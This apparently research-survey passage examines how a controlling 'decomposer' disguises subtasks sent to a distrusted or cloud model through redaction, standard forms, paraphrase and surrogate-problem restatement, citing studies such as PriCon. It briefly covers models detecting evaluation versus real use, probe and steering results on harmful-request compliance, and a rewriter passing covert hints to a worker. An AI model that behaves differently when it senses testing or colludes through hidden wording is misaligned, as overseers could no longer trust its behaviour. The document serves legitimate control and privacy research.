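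The metric counts surviving text rather than correct guesses. An item counts as partly leaked if any four consecutive characters of it remain, and ordinary words can easily produce such a match. On the implied-identity prompts, only 11.4% of items survived redaction whole, so most of the 95.0% comes from these partial matches. In a small test of meaning, a 3-billion-parameter model read 20 of these texts and judged whether each still identified the person or organization. It judged that 95% of the originals, 95% of the redacted versions and 100% of the rephrased ones did. Judgments from a small model on 20 texts are weak evidence, but they fit the obvious explanation that the relationships in the text identify the subject, and that neither redaction nor rephrasing removed them.

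All the prompts are synthetic, and the 500 with personal data come from 18 templates, so the software would probably miss more in real requests. A subtask's purpose is usually implied by context, like the implied identities, rather than stated in a recognizable format like a phone number. Ordinary words such as "ward", "admissions" and "reserve" can hint at the purpose, but no list of sensitive types would include them.

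### Leaving the editing to a local model

A decomposer that edits thousands of subtasks has to automate the editing, usually with a small model it can run itself. Li, Raghuram and colleagues tested this on real ChatGPT requests that contained personal data, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one. The final answer was at least as good as the original ChatGPT answer 85.5% of the time, and the prompts sent to the remote model contained 7.5% of the private items. GPT-4o-mini scored 88.2% when given the full requests and 77.2% when the private items were blanked out. The local model alone scored 81.5%, so on these requests it did better than the remote model did with plain redaction.

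*P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into more steps. A local model splits the request, flags the pieces that contain personal data, and decides which to answer itself. It paraphrases any flagged piece before sending it to the cloud, replacing names with descriptions such as "my manager", and puts the specifics back at the end. With the best of three local models, the system sent 15.6% of the marked identifiers in 600 real requests. The same local model answering alone sent none and gave better answers, matching or beating the unprotected cloud answer on 87.7% of requests, compared with 69.0% for the full system.

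On 60 of the 600 requests, the system returned nothing. The splitting step had dropped the instruction and kept the material it applied to, and the next step then classified that material as needing no answer. Leakage also depended heavily on the choice of local model. On a second, synthetic benchmark, the system leaked none of the marked identifiers with Gemma 4 and 66.3% of them with Llama 3.2.

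Ryu and colleagues did not specifically choose requests that were too hard for the local model, so their test can't show how much the system would help when the local model needs a stronger one. It does show that editing a request can hurt the answer more than the outside help improves it. A decomposer should at least check that editing has not changed the question in the subtask.

### What removal costs the worker

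The most obvious problem is that a rewriter can remove too much. In one PAPILLON test, a user requested an email applying for an operations job at a named company and mentioned an attached résumé. The rewriter replaced the name with "a company" and left out the attachment, and the answer was worse than the answer to the original request. In another case, the rewriter should have asked the remote model to reword an email but instead asked it about cheap ways to travel. Rewriters also invent details. Huang and colleagues found that 6.6% of their trained rewriter's outputs added a sensitive detail that was not in the request, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child's heart.

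Replacing names with general descriptions can create ambiguous references, which are easy to miss. If a subtask mentions two managers and the decomposer calls each of them "my manager", the worker may treat them as one person, and the decomposer then can't tell which name to restore. Numbered placeholders prevent this, as long as the decomposer notices when "St Mary's", "the hospital" and "it" all refer to the same place.

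The closest parallel to the safety use is in finance, where researchers hide a company's identity from the model that analyzes news about it. A model asked to predict a share price from an old news story may rely on what it learned in training about what happened next. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) proposed replacing company names to prevent this and to keep other information the model has learned about the company from distracting it.

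Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured how removing identifying details affects a model's predictions. They had GPT-4o-mini read original and anonymized transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade within a year. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have learned the outcomes from that data. Estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than those from the anonymized ones. Adding the anonymized estimates to the original ones did not improve the predictions by a statistically significant amount.

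They then compared the passages that the model cited in each case. About 41% of the loss came from evidence that anonymization had removed or that the model no longer picked out. The other 59% came from passages it still cited but judged differently. For example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs is a bad sign at a retailer close to bankruptcy but may be a good one at a profitable technology company. The two announcements read the same once the name and the number are masked. Company names, people's names and numbers carried more of the useful information than places did.

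A decomposer could get some of this back by replacing a name with the fact that matters, such as "a retailer close to bankruptcy", but that restores some of the context it was trying to hide. Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that models can often work out which company a masked text describes. When they can, anonymization reduces accuracy without hiding much.

### What deletion cannot reach

The edited ventilator subtask no longer mentions hospitals, flu or ventilators, and a worker could take it for a question about delivery vans. It is still recognizable as an allocation problem, because the worker needs the stock limit and the priorities to solve it. Deleting only names and figures hides even less, and in tests by Wang and colleagues it barely lowered a cloud model's success at guessing the purpose. This kind of editing suits cases where the secret is a specific detail, such as which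 hospital is short of ventilators, but it doesn't hide the fact that someone is rationing.

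## Paraphrasing subtasks and putting them in a standard form

Even after a decomposer deletes what the worker doesn't need, the wording of what is left can reveal the subtask's purpose. Asking a worker to "triage" 60 units rather than "divide" them suggests a hospital. The decomposer can *paraphrase* the subtask, changing the wording but keeping the meaning. Or it can use a *standard form*, one fixed way of writing that kind of subtask, which replaces every equivalent wording.

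### Why a standard form hides more

Suppose an observer may receive any of these four requests, each followed by an instruction to minimize the total shortage, weighted by priority:

1. Divide 60 units between A, which needs 40 and has priority 3, and B, which needs 30 and has priority 1.
2. A needs 40 units (priority 3) and B needs 30 (priority 1). Split 60 between them.
3. Triage 60 units. A needs 40 (priority 3) and B needs 30 (priority 1).
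4. We have 60 units for the surge. A needs 40 and has priority 3, and B needs 30 and has priority 1.

Half the clients are hospitals and half are warehouses. Hospitals use all four wordings equally often, and warehouses use only the first two. An observer who reads "triage" or "surge" knows that the client is a hospital, and this happens a quarter of the time. The neutral wordings also leak a little, because hospitals use them only half the time. An observer who sees one and guesses a warehouse is right two times in three. Overall, the observer is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

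A paraphraser might turn "triage" into "divide", but it might also write "decide who gets the units first", which still hints at an emergency. The standard form is the same for all four:

> Type: divide a total. Total: 60. Claims: a = 40, weight 3; b = 30, weight 1. Minimize: the sum of weight × unmet claim. Return: amounts for a and b.

The observer is back to 50%. In general, let $S$ be the purpose, $X$ the original subtask and $c$ the standardizing function. The observer learns only which class of equivalent subtasks it received. Anyone who has $X$ can work out $c(X)$, so $c(X)$ cannot contain more information about the purpose than $X$ does:

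$$I(S;c(X)) \le I(S;X)$$

This is the *data-processing inequality*. It also covers a paraphrase $p(X)$, but the standard form does at least as well as any paraphrase. Since $p$ keeps the meaning, $c(p(X)) = c(X)$, and therefore

$$I(S;c(X)) = I(S;c(p(X))) \le I(S;p(X)) \le I(S;X)$$

No rewrite that keeps the exact meaning can leak less than the standard form. In the example, the mutual information falls from 0.31 bits to zero.

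The argument depends on the rewriter seeing only the subtask. If the rewriter is also given information about the epidemic, that information may affect its wording, and the result could leak more than the original did. The function $c$ must also produce exactly the same text for every equivalent wording. This is hard because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, and ordinary language is messier than code. In practice, a standard form merges only some of the equivalent wordings, but merging more never increases the leakage.

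### Converting a subtask

The decomposer first chooses a schema, a list of fields required for every subtask of a given kind. The schema should suit many kinds of job. A field called "beds" would put back the context that the conversion was meant to remove, and a schema that only one client uses would identify the client. A program or a small language model then fills in the fields. If a detail affects the answer but doesn't fit any field, the schema needs another one.

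Next, the decomposer standardizes the order and the units. A hospital might list its most urgent site first and a warehouse might list its sites alphabetically, so the decomposer sorts them by a fixed rule, such as largest claim first. It writes "a week" and "7 days" the same way. In this example it could also divide the amounts by ten and multiply the answer by ten afterwards, which would hide the size of the stock. It renames the sites a and b only after these steps, because labels assigned before sorting would preserve the original order.

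Finally, a second reader checks that the answer hasn't changed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models handle reworded questions. It counts a rewrite as preserving the meaning if it doesn't change the expected answer or remove information needed to reach it, and this criterion would suit a decomposer too. A language model checked samples of every type of rewrite, three experts checked the riskiest types, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. But these were benchmark questions with known answers. A decomposer usually doesn't know the answer, so its second reader has to compare the two texts field by field, or solve a smaller version of the problem with both wordings. It is also worth converting several wordings of one subtask to see whether the results are identical.

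### Who does the rewriting

The rewriter receives the original subtask, as a redacting model does, so the decomposer has to trust it. The rewriter in *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) runs entirely offline. Wang and colleagues add a local reviewer, which checks each message for exposed values and clues to the purpose before it goes to the cloud, and sends it back for revision if the message fails the check.

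When paraphrasing is used for safety, a copy of the distrusted worker would be a poor rewriter because it could pass hints to the worker through its choice of words. A strict standard form leaves little room for hints because each subtask has only one correct text, and a second reader can spot any departure from it.

Even an honest rewriter can change the meaning. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences and used another model to judge whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 37.5–64% of scientific findings and 24–38% of sentences from radiology reports. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a report listed a lung disease among the possible explanations for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. Some models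 altered certainty more often when they also changed the style. When a Claude 4.5 model rewrote the scientific findings as newspaper copy, the share with altered certainty rose from 48% to 75%.

People often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, so these rates are approximate. But the error matters to a decomposer, because a worker told that a site "needs" 30 ventilators will plan differently from one told that it "may need" them. Asking the models to preserve certainty reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. A standard form can have a separate field for uncertainty, which makes an omission easier to notice.

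Errors also build up when a model rewrites its own rewrites. The Claude model raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that news articles also lost factual accuracy when models rephrased them up to 100 times, despite instructions to keep the full meaning. Accuracy was still falling at the end. If a reviewer rejects a rewrite, the decomposer should therefore start again from the original.

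### How well rewording works as a disguise

Paraphrasing is the most common way people try to disguise text, and it works badly. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 people short texts from which a language model could infer something about the writer, such as their job, and asked them to rewrite the texts to prevent this. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's when it was given the same information.

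The researchers then sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. About 60% used paraphrasing, and 37% of those worked, compared with 63% of rewrites that deleted something and 67% of those that made a detail vaguer. They had picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so the figures are useful only for comparing strategies. In one text by a taxi driver, a participant changed "driving them around" to "when I gave them rides", and the model still inferred the job. ChatGPT changed it to "when interacting with them", which worked because it removed the driving. These were personal facts in synthetic online comments, but a subtask's purpose can likewise survive a change of synonyms.

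Computer code is a better test of standard forms, because every name in a program can be replaced consistently without changing what the program does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarize code before and after renaming. GPT-4o recognized one program as the game Minesweeper when it had the original names, but with meaningless names it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

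The table gives the scores before and after renaming. A higher summary score means the model's summary captured more of the code's purpose, so a fall is good for the decomposer. The last column shows how often the model correctly predicted the code's output, so a fall there is a drawback.

| Model | Summary, ordinary code | Summary, contest code | Output, ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | 73.4 → 70.1 | 76.6 → 70.2 |
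| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 92.6 → 86.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 90.0 → 85.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 | 81.1 → 83.4 |

Renaming hid a good deal about ordinary code, where names describe what things are for, but little about programming contest solutions, which mostly use names like "n" and "s". A function that turned a string into a palindrome was recognizable from its steps alone.

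Models can also guess some of the missing names. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested three models on 51 Java projects after a program had scrambled the names in the code. The models recovered at most 16% of the original names exactly, and at most 33% of data field names. Exact matches understate how much the models worked out. For example, one model proposed "getResource" for "getURL". The scrambling also leaves the names of outside software libraries unchanged, and those can be strong clues.

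### When the worker fails to guess but still has the clues

A worker that guesses the purpose wrongly may still have information about it in its activations, the numbers it computes while reading. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026) looked for this gap between guesses and activations in 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, as they tried to tell tests from real use.

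In one experiment, models judged whether each of 400 prompts was typical of testing or of real use. The researchers then repeated the test with rewritten prompts. In the mildest rewrite, a language model picked the best of three neutral paraphrases. This lowered average accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, so the paraphrases leaked less about the context. Of the 36 models, 13 did significantly worse, but others did better. A decomposer therefore can't assume that a paraphrase that hides the context from one worker will hide it from another.

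The other rewrites added text to the prompt. For one model, Gemma 2 9B Instruct, the researchers also trained a *probe* (a classifier that takes the model's activations as input) on original prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of prompts it hadn't seen. An AUROC of 0.5 again means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Prompt | Model's accuracy | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 0.996 |
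| Asks for step-by-step reasoning in a fixed format | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| States that the AI is undergoing testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| Also explains how training could change the AI's values | 33.8% | 0.991 |

The model's answers fell below chance, although the probe could still separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. The answers got worse partly because the added text changed the model's default answer. When the prompt mentioned testing, the model answered "test" 42 percentage points more often, so it was right about more of the test prompts and wrong about far more of the real ones.

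The result is weaker evidence against paraphrasing than it looks. It comes from one model, and the rewrites kept the original clues, so a probe would be expected to still detect them. Another type of probe, tested on about three dozen models, reached AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.86 at each model's best layer, and the average over all layers was usually close to 0.5.

Still, a worker may act on information that it doesn't report. When the researchers pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations along the direction that separates test prompts from real ones, its rate of complying with harmful requests changed by 7.5 percentage points. Random pushes didn't reproduce the effect.

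The same research gives some support to standard forms. Tests usually look different from real requests, so a model that tells them apart may be responding to layout rather than context. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated layout from context by including real requests laid out like benchmark questions and tests written as casual conversation. On these prompts, the best of 32 open models in the later study reached an AUROC of 0.622. Gemma 2 9B Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. If routine and important subtasks all use the same form, a worker that relies on layout has little basis for telling them apart.

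A probe can help choose the standard form. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven more realistic versions of each test prompt, then used a probe to select the one that looked most like real use. A decomposer could choose a schema this way, but it should do so once for each type of subtask, because a separate choice for every subtask could depend on the original wording and leak some of it.

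### What rewording costs

Older models could be extremely sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompt formats with the same meaning. Newer models are much less sensitive to paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues tested three kinds of paraphrase on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst kind reduced accuracy by 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5, at most 1.2 points for six open models, and 5.66 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

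Some paraphrases even raised the scores of open models, perhaps because a language model's rewrites use more standard language. Layout can matter more than wording. Adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around a prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by up to 21.6 points, so a decomposer should test the punctuation and spacing of its standard form too. It should also choose names carefully. When Le and colleagues replaced every name in a program with long, nearly identical strings, DeepSeek V3's accuracy in predicting the program's output fell from 90.0% to 69.3%.

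Some of the measured performance loss isn't real. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which rejected correct answers in unexpected words. In the code experiments, part of the loss came from models no longer recognizing programs they had memorized. When GPT-4o was given new inputs to contest programs, it repeated the old output 13 times with the original names and at most five times after renaming. A decomposer may benefit if the worker doesn't recognize a familiar problem.

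*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) links a model's steadiness under rewording to how well it does the task. Rewording therefore probably hurts performance most on subtasks near the limit of the worker's ability, which are often the ones the decomposer most needs help with. The decomposer can recover some of the loss by trying several standard forms on harmless examples and keeping the one that works best. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five models on 120 tasks and found that adjusting a prompt's vocabulary or grammar could improve their performance.

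### Purpose in the meaning itself

The information in a subtask splits into two parts:

$$I(S;X) = I(S;c(X)) + I(S;X \mid c(X))$$

The last term is what the wording reveals to someone who already knows the meaning. A perfect standard form removes all of it and leaves the rest unchanged. In the allocation example, the standard form hid the hospital completely only because hospitals and warehouses were equally likely to send the same problem. If warehouses never set priorities, the two weights would identify the hospital however the problem was worded.

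Removing every trace of the setting still leaves the requested computation visible. When Wang and colleagues, who devised the hospital example, reduced tasks to neutral mathematical descriptions, the cloud model's first guess at the context was right only 1–3% of the time, but its first guess at the operation was still right 48–49% of the time.

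## Restating a subtask as a different problem

To hide the operation as well as the context, the decomposer has to give the worker a *surrogate task*, a different-looking problem whose solution it can convert into a solution of the real one. It also keeps a *recovery map*, a private record of how the parts of the surrogate correspond to the parts of the real task. For example, the worker might look for the shortest route through a network without knowing that each route represents a way of dividing ventilators among hospitals.

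The idea comes from numerical computing. Atallah and Rice (1998), in *Secure Outsourcing of Scientific Computations*, looked for ways that oil and finance companies could use outside computing centers without revealing their data or results. To multiply two secret $n \times n$ matrices, $M_1$ and $M_2$, the customer picks random matrices $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$, which shuffle and rescale rows or columns and are easy to undo. It sends the center

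$$X = P_1 M_1 P_2^{-1}, \qquad Y = P_2 M_2 P_3^{-1}$$

The center returns $XY = P_1 M_1 M_2 P_3^{-1}$, and the customer removes $P_1$ and $P_3$ to get $M_1 M_2$. The random matrices are the recovery map. Disguising the matrices takes about $n^2$ steps and multiplying them takes about $n^3$, so the customer saves work when the matrices are large. The center doesn't see the original numbers, but it knows that it is multiplying matrices.

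Laud and Pankova (2013), in *On the (Im)possibility of Privately Outsourcing Linear Programming*, state the requirement in general terms. A function $F$ takes a task $T$ and some random choices $r$, and produces a surrogate $T'$ and a private record $s$. A function $G$ uses the record to convert a solution back:

$$(T', s) = F(T; r) \ \text{ and } \ S' \text{ solves } T' \;\Rightarrow\; G(S', s) \text{ solves } T$$

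This must hold for every correct solution $S'$ that the worker could return. Using $F$ and $G$ must also take less work than solving $T$, or the decomposer might as well do the task itself.

### From hospitals to networks

PriCon, Wang and colleagues' system, applies this idea to requests in ordinary language. The local model sends the cloud model a restated task, with placeholders for the sensitive values, and the cloud model returns a method, such as an algorithm or a program outline. The local model then translates the method back, fills in the real values, runs it and checks the result against the original requirements.

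Suppose the health authority in the hospital example wants to hide only the context. PriCon first reduces the task to neutral mathematics, calling hospitals "demand groups" and supplies "resource types". It then writes a new story around the mathematics, in which AI training jobs with different priorities compete for a limited number of GPUs, the processors they run on. The recovery map pairs each job with a hospital and each type of GPU with a kind of supply.

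A procedure for sharing out GPUs also works for medical supplies because the operation is the same. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units, have priority weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and share a stock of 10. The GPU procedure gives them 6, 2 and 2 units, which is the best division if harm grows with the square of the shortage.

Hiding the operation takes another step. For one kind of supply, the authority's problem is

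$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,\ell_h(d_h - x_h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_h \le d_h, \quad \sum_{h=1}^{H} x_h \le B$$

There are $H$ hospitals and $B$ units in stock. Hospital $h$ needs $d_h$ units, has priority $w_h$ and receives a whole number $x_h$ of units. The function $\ell_h$ gives the harm from a shortage of a given size.

PriCon turns this into a search for the shortest path through a *layered graph*, a set of points arranged in rows, where each step leads from one row to the next. Each point in row $h$ stands for a possible total number of units given to the first $h$ hospitals. A step from $b$ to $b + x_h$ means giving $x_h$ units to hospital $h$, and its length is $w_h\,\ell_h(d_h - x_h)$. Every complete path is therefore a permitted division of the stock, and the shortest path is the division that does the least harm.

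Finally, PriCon describes the graph as a communications network. The points become states of the network, the steps become links, and the harm becomes transmission cost. The cloud model then plans routes from one gateway to another.

### A small example by hand

Suppose two hospitals share three ventilators. St Mary's needs three and has priority 2, while Lakeside needs two and has priority 1. The harm from a shortage is its square multiplied by the hospital's priority. The harm at St Mary's is then 18, 8, 2 or 0 if it gets 0, 1, 2 or 3 ventilators, and the harm at Lakeside is 4, 1 or 0 if it gets 0, 1 or 2.

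The path starts at 0, because nobody has received anything. The first step leads to 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on what St Mary's gets. The second step adds Lakeside's share, and the total can't go above 3. For each point in the middle row, the table shows the cheapest way to finish:

| Total after St Mary's | Cost of first step | Cheapest second step | Cost of second step | Cost of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
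| 0 | 18 | 0 → 2 | 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 → 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 → 3 | 1 | **3** |
| 3 | 0 | 3 → 3 | 4 | 4 |

The path with the lowest total weight is 0 → 2 → 3. The decomposer reads the allocation from the increases along this path, so St Mary's gets two ventilators and Lakeside gets one. The path that gives St Mary's everything it asked for has a total weight of 4.

In a larger graph, the worker doesn't need to list every path. It can go through the rows in order and keep only the lowest cost of reaching each point:

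$$C_h(b) = \min_{x}\left[\,C_{h-1}(b - x) + w_h\,\ell_h(d_h - x)\,\right], \qquad C_0(0) = 0$$

With 12 hospitals and 60 ventilators, the graph has at most about 21,000 steps, which a computer can process almost instantly.

### Reviewing the messages

PriCon's local reviewer looks for exposed values and clues to the purpose, and also checks whether the recovery map can turn the answer back into a solution. The local model can rewrite a rejected message only a set number of times. Fixing one failure can cause another, because a more thorough disguise makes the answer harder to convert back.

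If the returned method doesn't work, PriCon describes the difficulty in terms of the surrogate problem, so that the follow-up question doesn't reveal the original one. For example, it might prompt the cloud model to break one stage of the routing method into simpler steps. The reviewer checks the follow-up question too.

PriCon also saves successful restatements and their recovery maps for use on similar tasks. It describes each task by its problem type, the decisions to make, the objective and the constraints. A program converts each description into numbers that represent its meaning, scores the new task's similarity to a saved one on each of the four, and averages the scores. Reusing a close match cut the number of exchanges to about a fifth on some demanding tasks. Below a similarity of about 0.55, the old examples could add irrelevant material and increase the number of tokens, so Wang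 and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.6.

PriCon's leakage tests ran with reuse switched off, so the effect of reuse on leakage is unknown. If every allocation problem is restated as the same story about networks, an observer can easily link the subtasks, and working out one may reveal the rest. Anyone who stole the saved recovery maps could also decode old transcripts. Deleting each map after use would prevent this, but then later jobs couldn't reuse it.

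### What the cloud model could guess

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks from ten families, including logic puzzles, alibi checking, budget allocation, financial modeling and Python programming. They used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash in turn as the local model. The cloud model was always DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which they used both to help with the tasks and to guess the tasks' purpose from the full transcript.

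The table gives the share of first guesses that were right, the average number of LLM tokens per task and the average number of rounds of consultation. The ranges cover the three local models.

| What the cloud model received | Context | Operation | Both | Tokens (millions) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original task | 94–98% | 95–99% | 95–98% | 0.49–0.65 | 1 |
| The task without sensitive values | 93–96% | 95–99% | 93–96% | 0.34–0.39 | 1 |
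| The task among 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 6–7% | 2.48–2.86 | 7.8–9.0 |
| The task among 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 3–4% | 11.4–12.7 | 35.9–39.8 |
| Neutral mathematics, same operation | 1–3% | 48–49% | 0% | 2.29–2.51 | 7.2–7.9 |
| New story, same operation | 0% | 31–59% | 0% | 1.96–2.03 | 5.6–7.1 |
| Neutral mathematics, new operation | 1–3% | 1–2% | 0–3% | 2.39–2.60 | 5.8–7.7 |
| New story and new operation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.31–2.52 | 6.6–7.2 |

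Full restatement hid the purpose better than 20 decoys (fake requests sent alongside the real one), with about a fifth of the tokens. It used about as many tokens as five decoys, and roughly four to five times as many as sending the original task.

Changing the mathematics provided most of the protection for the operation. Adding a story removed the last few correct guesses when the operation had already changed, but its effect varied by local model when the operation stayed the same. The story lowered correct guesses from 49% to 31% with GPT-4o-mini, but raised them from 48% to 59% and 56% with the other two models. A concrete story about sharing out GPUs may be easier to recognize as an allocation problem than an abstract description. On budget allocation, the family closest to the hospital example, the cloud model identified the operation behind the new story 33–75% of the time.

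In another test, PriCon changed the operation but didn't have to hide the context. The cloud model identified the operation 2–3% of the time, compared with 0% when PriCon hid both. Changing the context is therefore safer even when the context isn't secret.

The table's main results for guessing both parts under the decoys are doubtful, because Wang and colleagues' results for each family average much higher, at about 20% with five decoys and 10–15% with 20. The decoys may therefore have worked less well than they appear to in the table.

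### An observer who knows the method

Wang and colleagues don't report telling the cloud model that the story might be a disguise, which a fair test would do. The scores of zero show that a model with no reason to doubt the story accepts it, but an observer told about the possible disguise might score above zero.

Research on planning suggests that a model may do much better when it knows there is something to decode. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small model to replace the names in planning problems with misleading ones. DeepSeek-R1's success rate on a simple task of reaching an object in a grid fell from 97% to 29%. When asked to work out what the names really meant, it recovered most of the meanings, even for the sets of names that had made it fail, and it planned well once it had translated them. A worker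 that is misled while solving a disguised subtask may therefore still work out what the subtask is really about if it tries to.

Some models recognize a disguised problem without being asked. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) replaced every name in eight kinds of planning problem with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it consistently recognized four of them from their structure alone, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and never recognized the other four. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) restated textbook problems as everyday ones. In one, a host splits friends among as few parties as possible so that no former couples meet, which is the same problem as coloring a graph. DeepSeek-R1 named the underlying textbook problem about 70% of the time.

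These models had to recognize the same operation under new names or in a new story. PriCon's full restatement also changes the operation, so an observer who recognizes a cheapest-path problem must still work out what the path stands for. The structure of the graph can help. In the ventilator example, second steps that add 0, 1 or 2 units cost 4, 1 or 0 wherever they start. A real network would rarely be so regular, and an informed observer could recognize that someone is dividing up a stock. PriCon hides this clue by withholding the numbers, but a decomposer that sends the worker the completed graph would reveal it.

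But many problems can take the same form. Wang and colleagues also turned a logic puzzle about people, floors, pets and jobs into a layered graph, with a story about planning the steps of a recipe. An observer who knows that a layered graph is probably a disguise still has to work out which problem it came from. As with a standard form, the protection is better when many jobs produce similar subtasks.

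Older disguises for numerical problems have a poor record against informed observers. Atallah and Rice warned that someone who knows the method may break a disguise without knowing the random choices behind it. In their example, a customer hides the number 69, repeated many times, by adding a different random number between 0 and 128 to each copy. The average of the disguised numbers approaches 133, so anyone who knows the method can subtract 64, the average of the added numbers, and get 69.

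Disguises for *linear programming* failed in a subtler way. Linear programming means choosing quantities that give the best total within a set of limits, where each quantity counts proportionally toward the total and the limits. The hospital problem is an example if harm is proportional to the shortage and the supplies are divisible. The usual disguises shuffle and rescale the quantities and mix the limits together, but they leave the geometric shape of the set of permitted answers largely intact. Laud and Pankova used that shape to break several proposed schemes efficiently in *New Attacks against Transformation-Based Privacy-Preserving Linear Programming* (2013).

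Laud and Pankova then proposed a stricter test in *On the (Im)possibility of Privately Outsourcing Linear Programming*. An attacker picks two problems with the same size, the same best answer and the same range for each quantity, then receives one of them in disguise and must identify which one it is. If the disguise is secure, the attacker can do essentially no better than guess. The usual disguises fail because the attacker can count certain corners of the set of permitted answers, and the disguise doesn't change that number. Laud and Pankova also showed that, under conditions they considered natural, a disguise that passed perfectly would itself provide most of what is needed to solve the problem. They concluded that, without radically new ideas, only cryptographic methods could disguise these problems securely.

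Their result covers disguising one linear program as another. PriCon changes the type of problem, so the result doesn't rule it out, but nobody has proved how much PriCon hides. The cryptographic test is also stricter than a decomposer may need. Learning the number of corners would break the disguise under that test but might not help anybody guess that a health authority is rationing ventilators.

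### Whether the answers get worse

Every arm of PriCon's experiment, including direct consultation and the decoys, solved 100% of its subtasks. With no difference in scores, the experiment can't show whether restatement makes the answers worse. It shows only that restatement can work on these tasks with several rounds of help.

Wang and colleagues also chose tasks that suited the method. They focused on tasks that PriCon can restate and convert back, and kept only those that all three local models had failed on their own. A model could fail because its reasoning was wrong, the task was too long, or the program was too slow or crashed. Sending an original task to the cloud used about half a million tokens on average, so length alone probably caused some of the failures. In those cases, a general method from the cloud could help a great deal, because the local model could run it on the data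 without reading everything at once.

It is also unclear how much the cloud model contributed. The hard part of the hospital problem is working out that it can become a layered graph, since finding the cheapest path is a standard exercise. The recipe version of the logic puzzle leaves the cloud model even less to do. Its board leaves out every arrangement that breaks a clue, so any complete path is a solution, and the cloud model only has to follow the arrows. But the local model has to build that board, and it could not solve the puzzle. Wang and colleagues could have measured the cloud model's contribution by asking each local model to solve its own restated tasks without help.

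Renaming alone can make planning problems much harder for a model. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gradually renamed the terms in block-stacking problems without changing the problems themselves. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. Renaming hurts stronger models less. When Corrêa and colleagues scrambled the names in 360 planning tasks, the number solved fell by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the scrambled tasks.

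A worker can make more mistakes when a problem is told as a story than when it is stated as plain mathematics. Duchnowski and colleagues had GPT-4o translate problems into code for a program that solves them exactly. When asked for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, GPT-4o got 86% right in textbook form and about 49% when the same problem appeared as an everyday story. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well on stories as on textbook versions of some problems, but much worse in a few cases. Reversing a familiar rule lowered accuracy more. DeepSeek-R1 solved every textbook graph-coloring problem in one set, but only 38% when points *without* a link had to have different colors.

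A decomposer can benefit from turning an unusual problem into a familiar one. PriCon's network story is a thinly disguised textbook problem, and a worker may handle it better than the original. The decomposer should avoid surrogates that look like a famous problem with one rule changed.

### Tasks that resist restatement

A question about what a particular drug does can't be restated as a question about another subject, because no recovery map can turn facts about network routing into facts about a drug. Wang and colleagues suggest using a local database for such questions. They also expect complex operations to be hard to restate, because the decomposer has to find a different problem whose answer can be reliably converted back into an answer to the original.

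Even the hospital example assumes that the supplies don't affect one another, which lets PriCon make a separate graph for each kind. If five kinds shared the same delivery trucks, each point would have to record how much of each had gone out. With up to 60 units of each, a single row could have more than 800 million points.

### Restating for a distrusted worker

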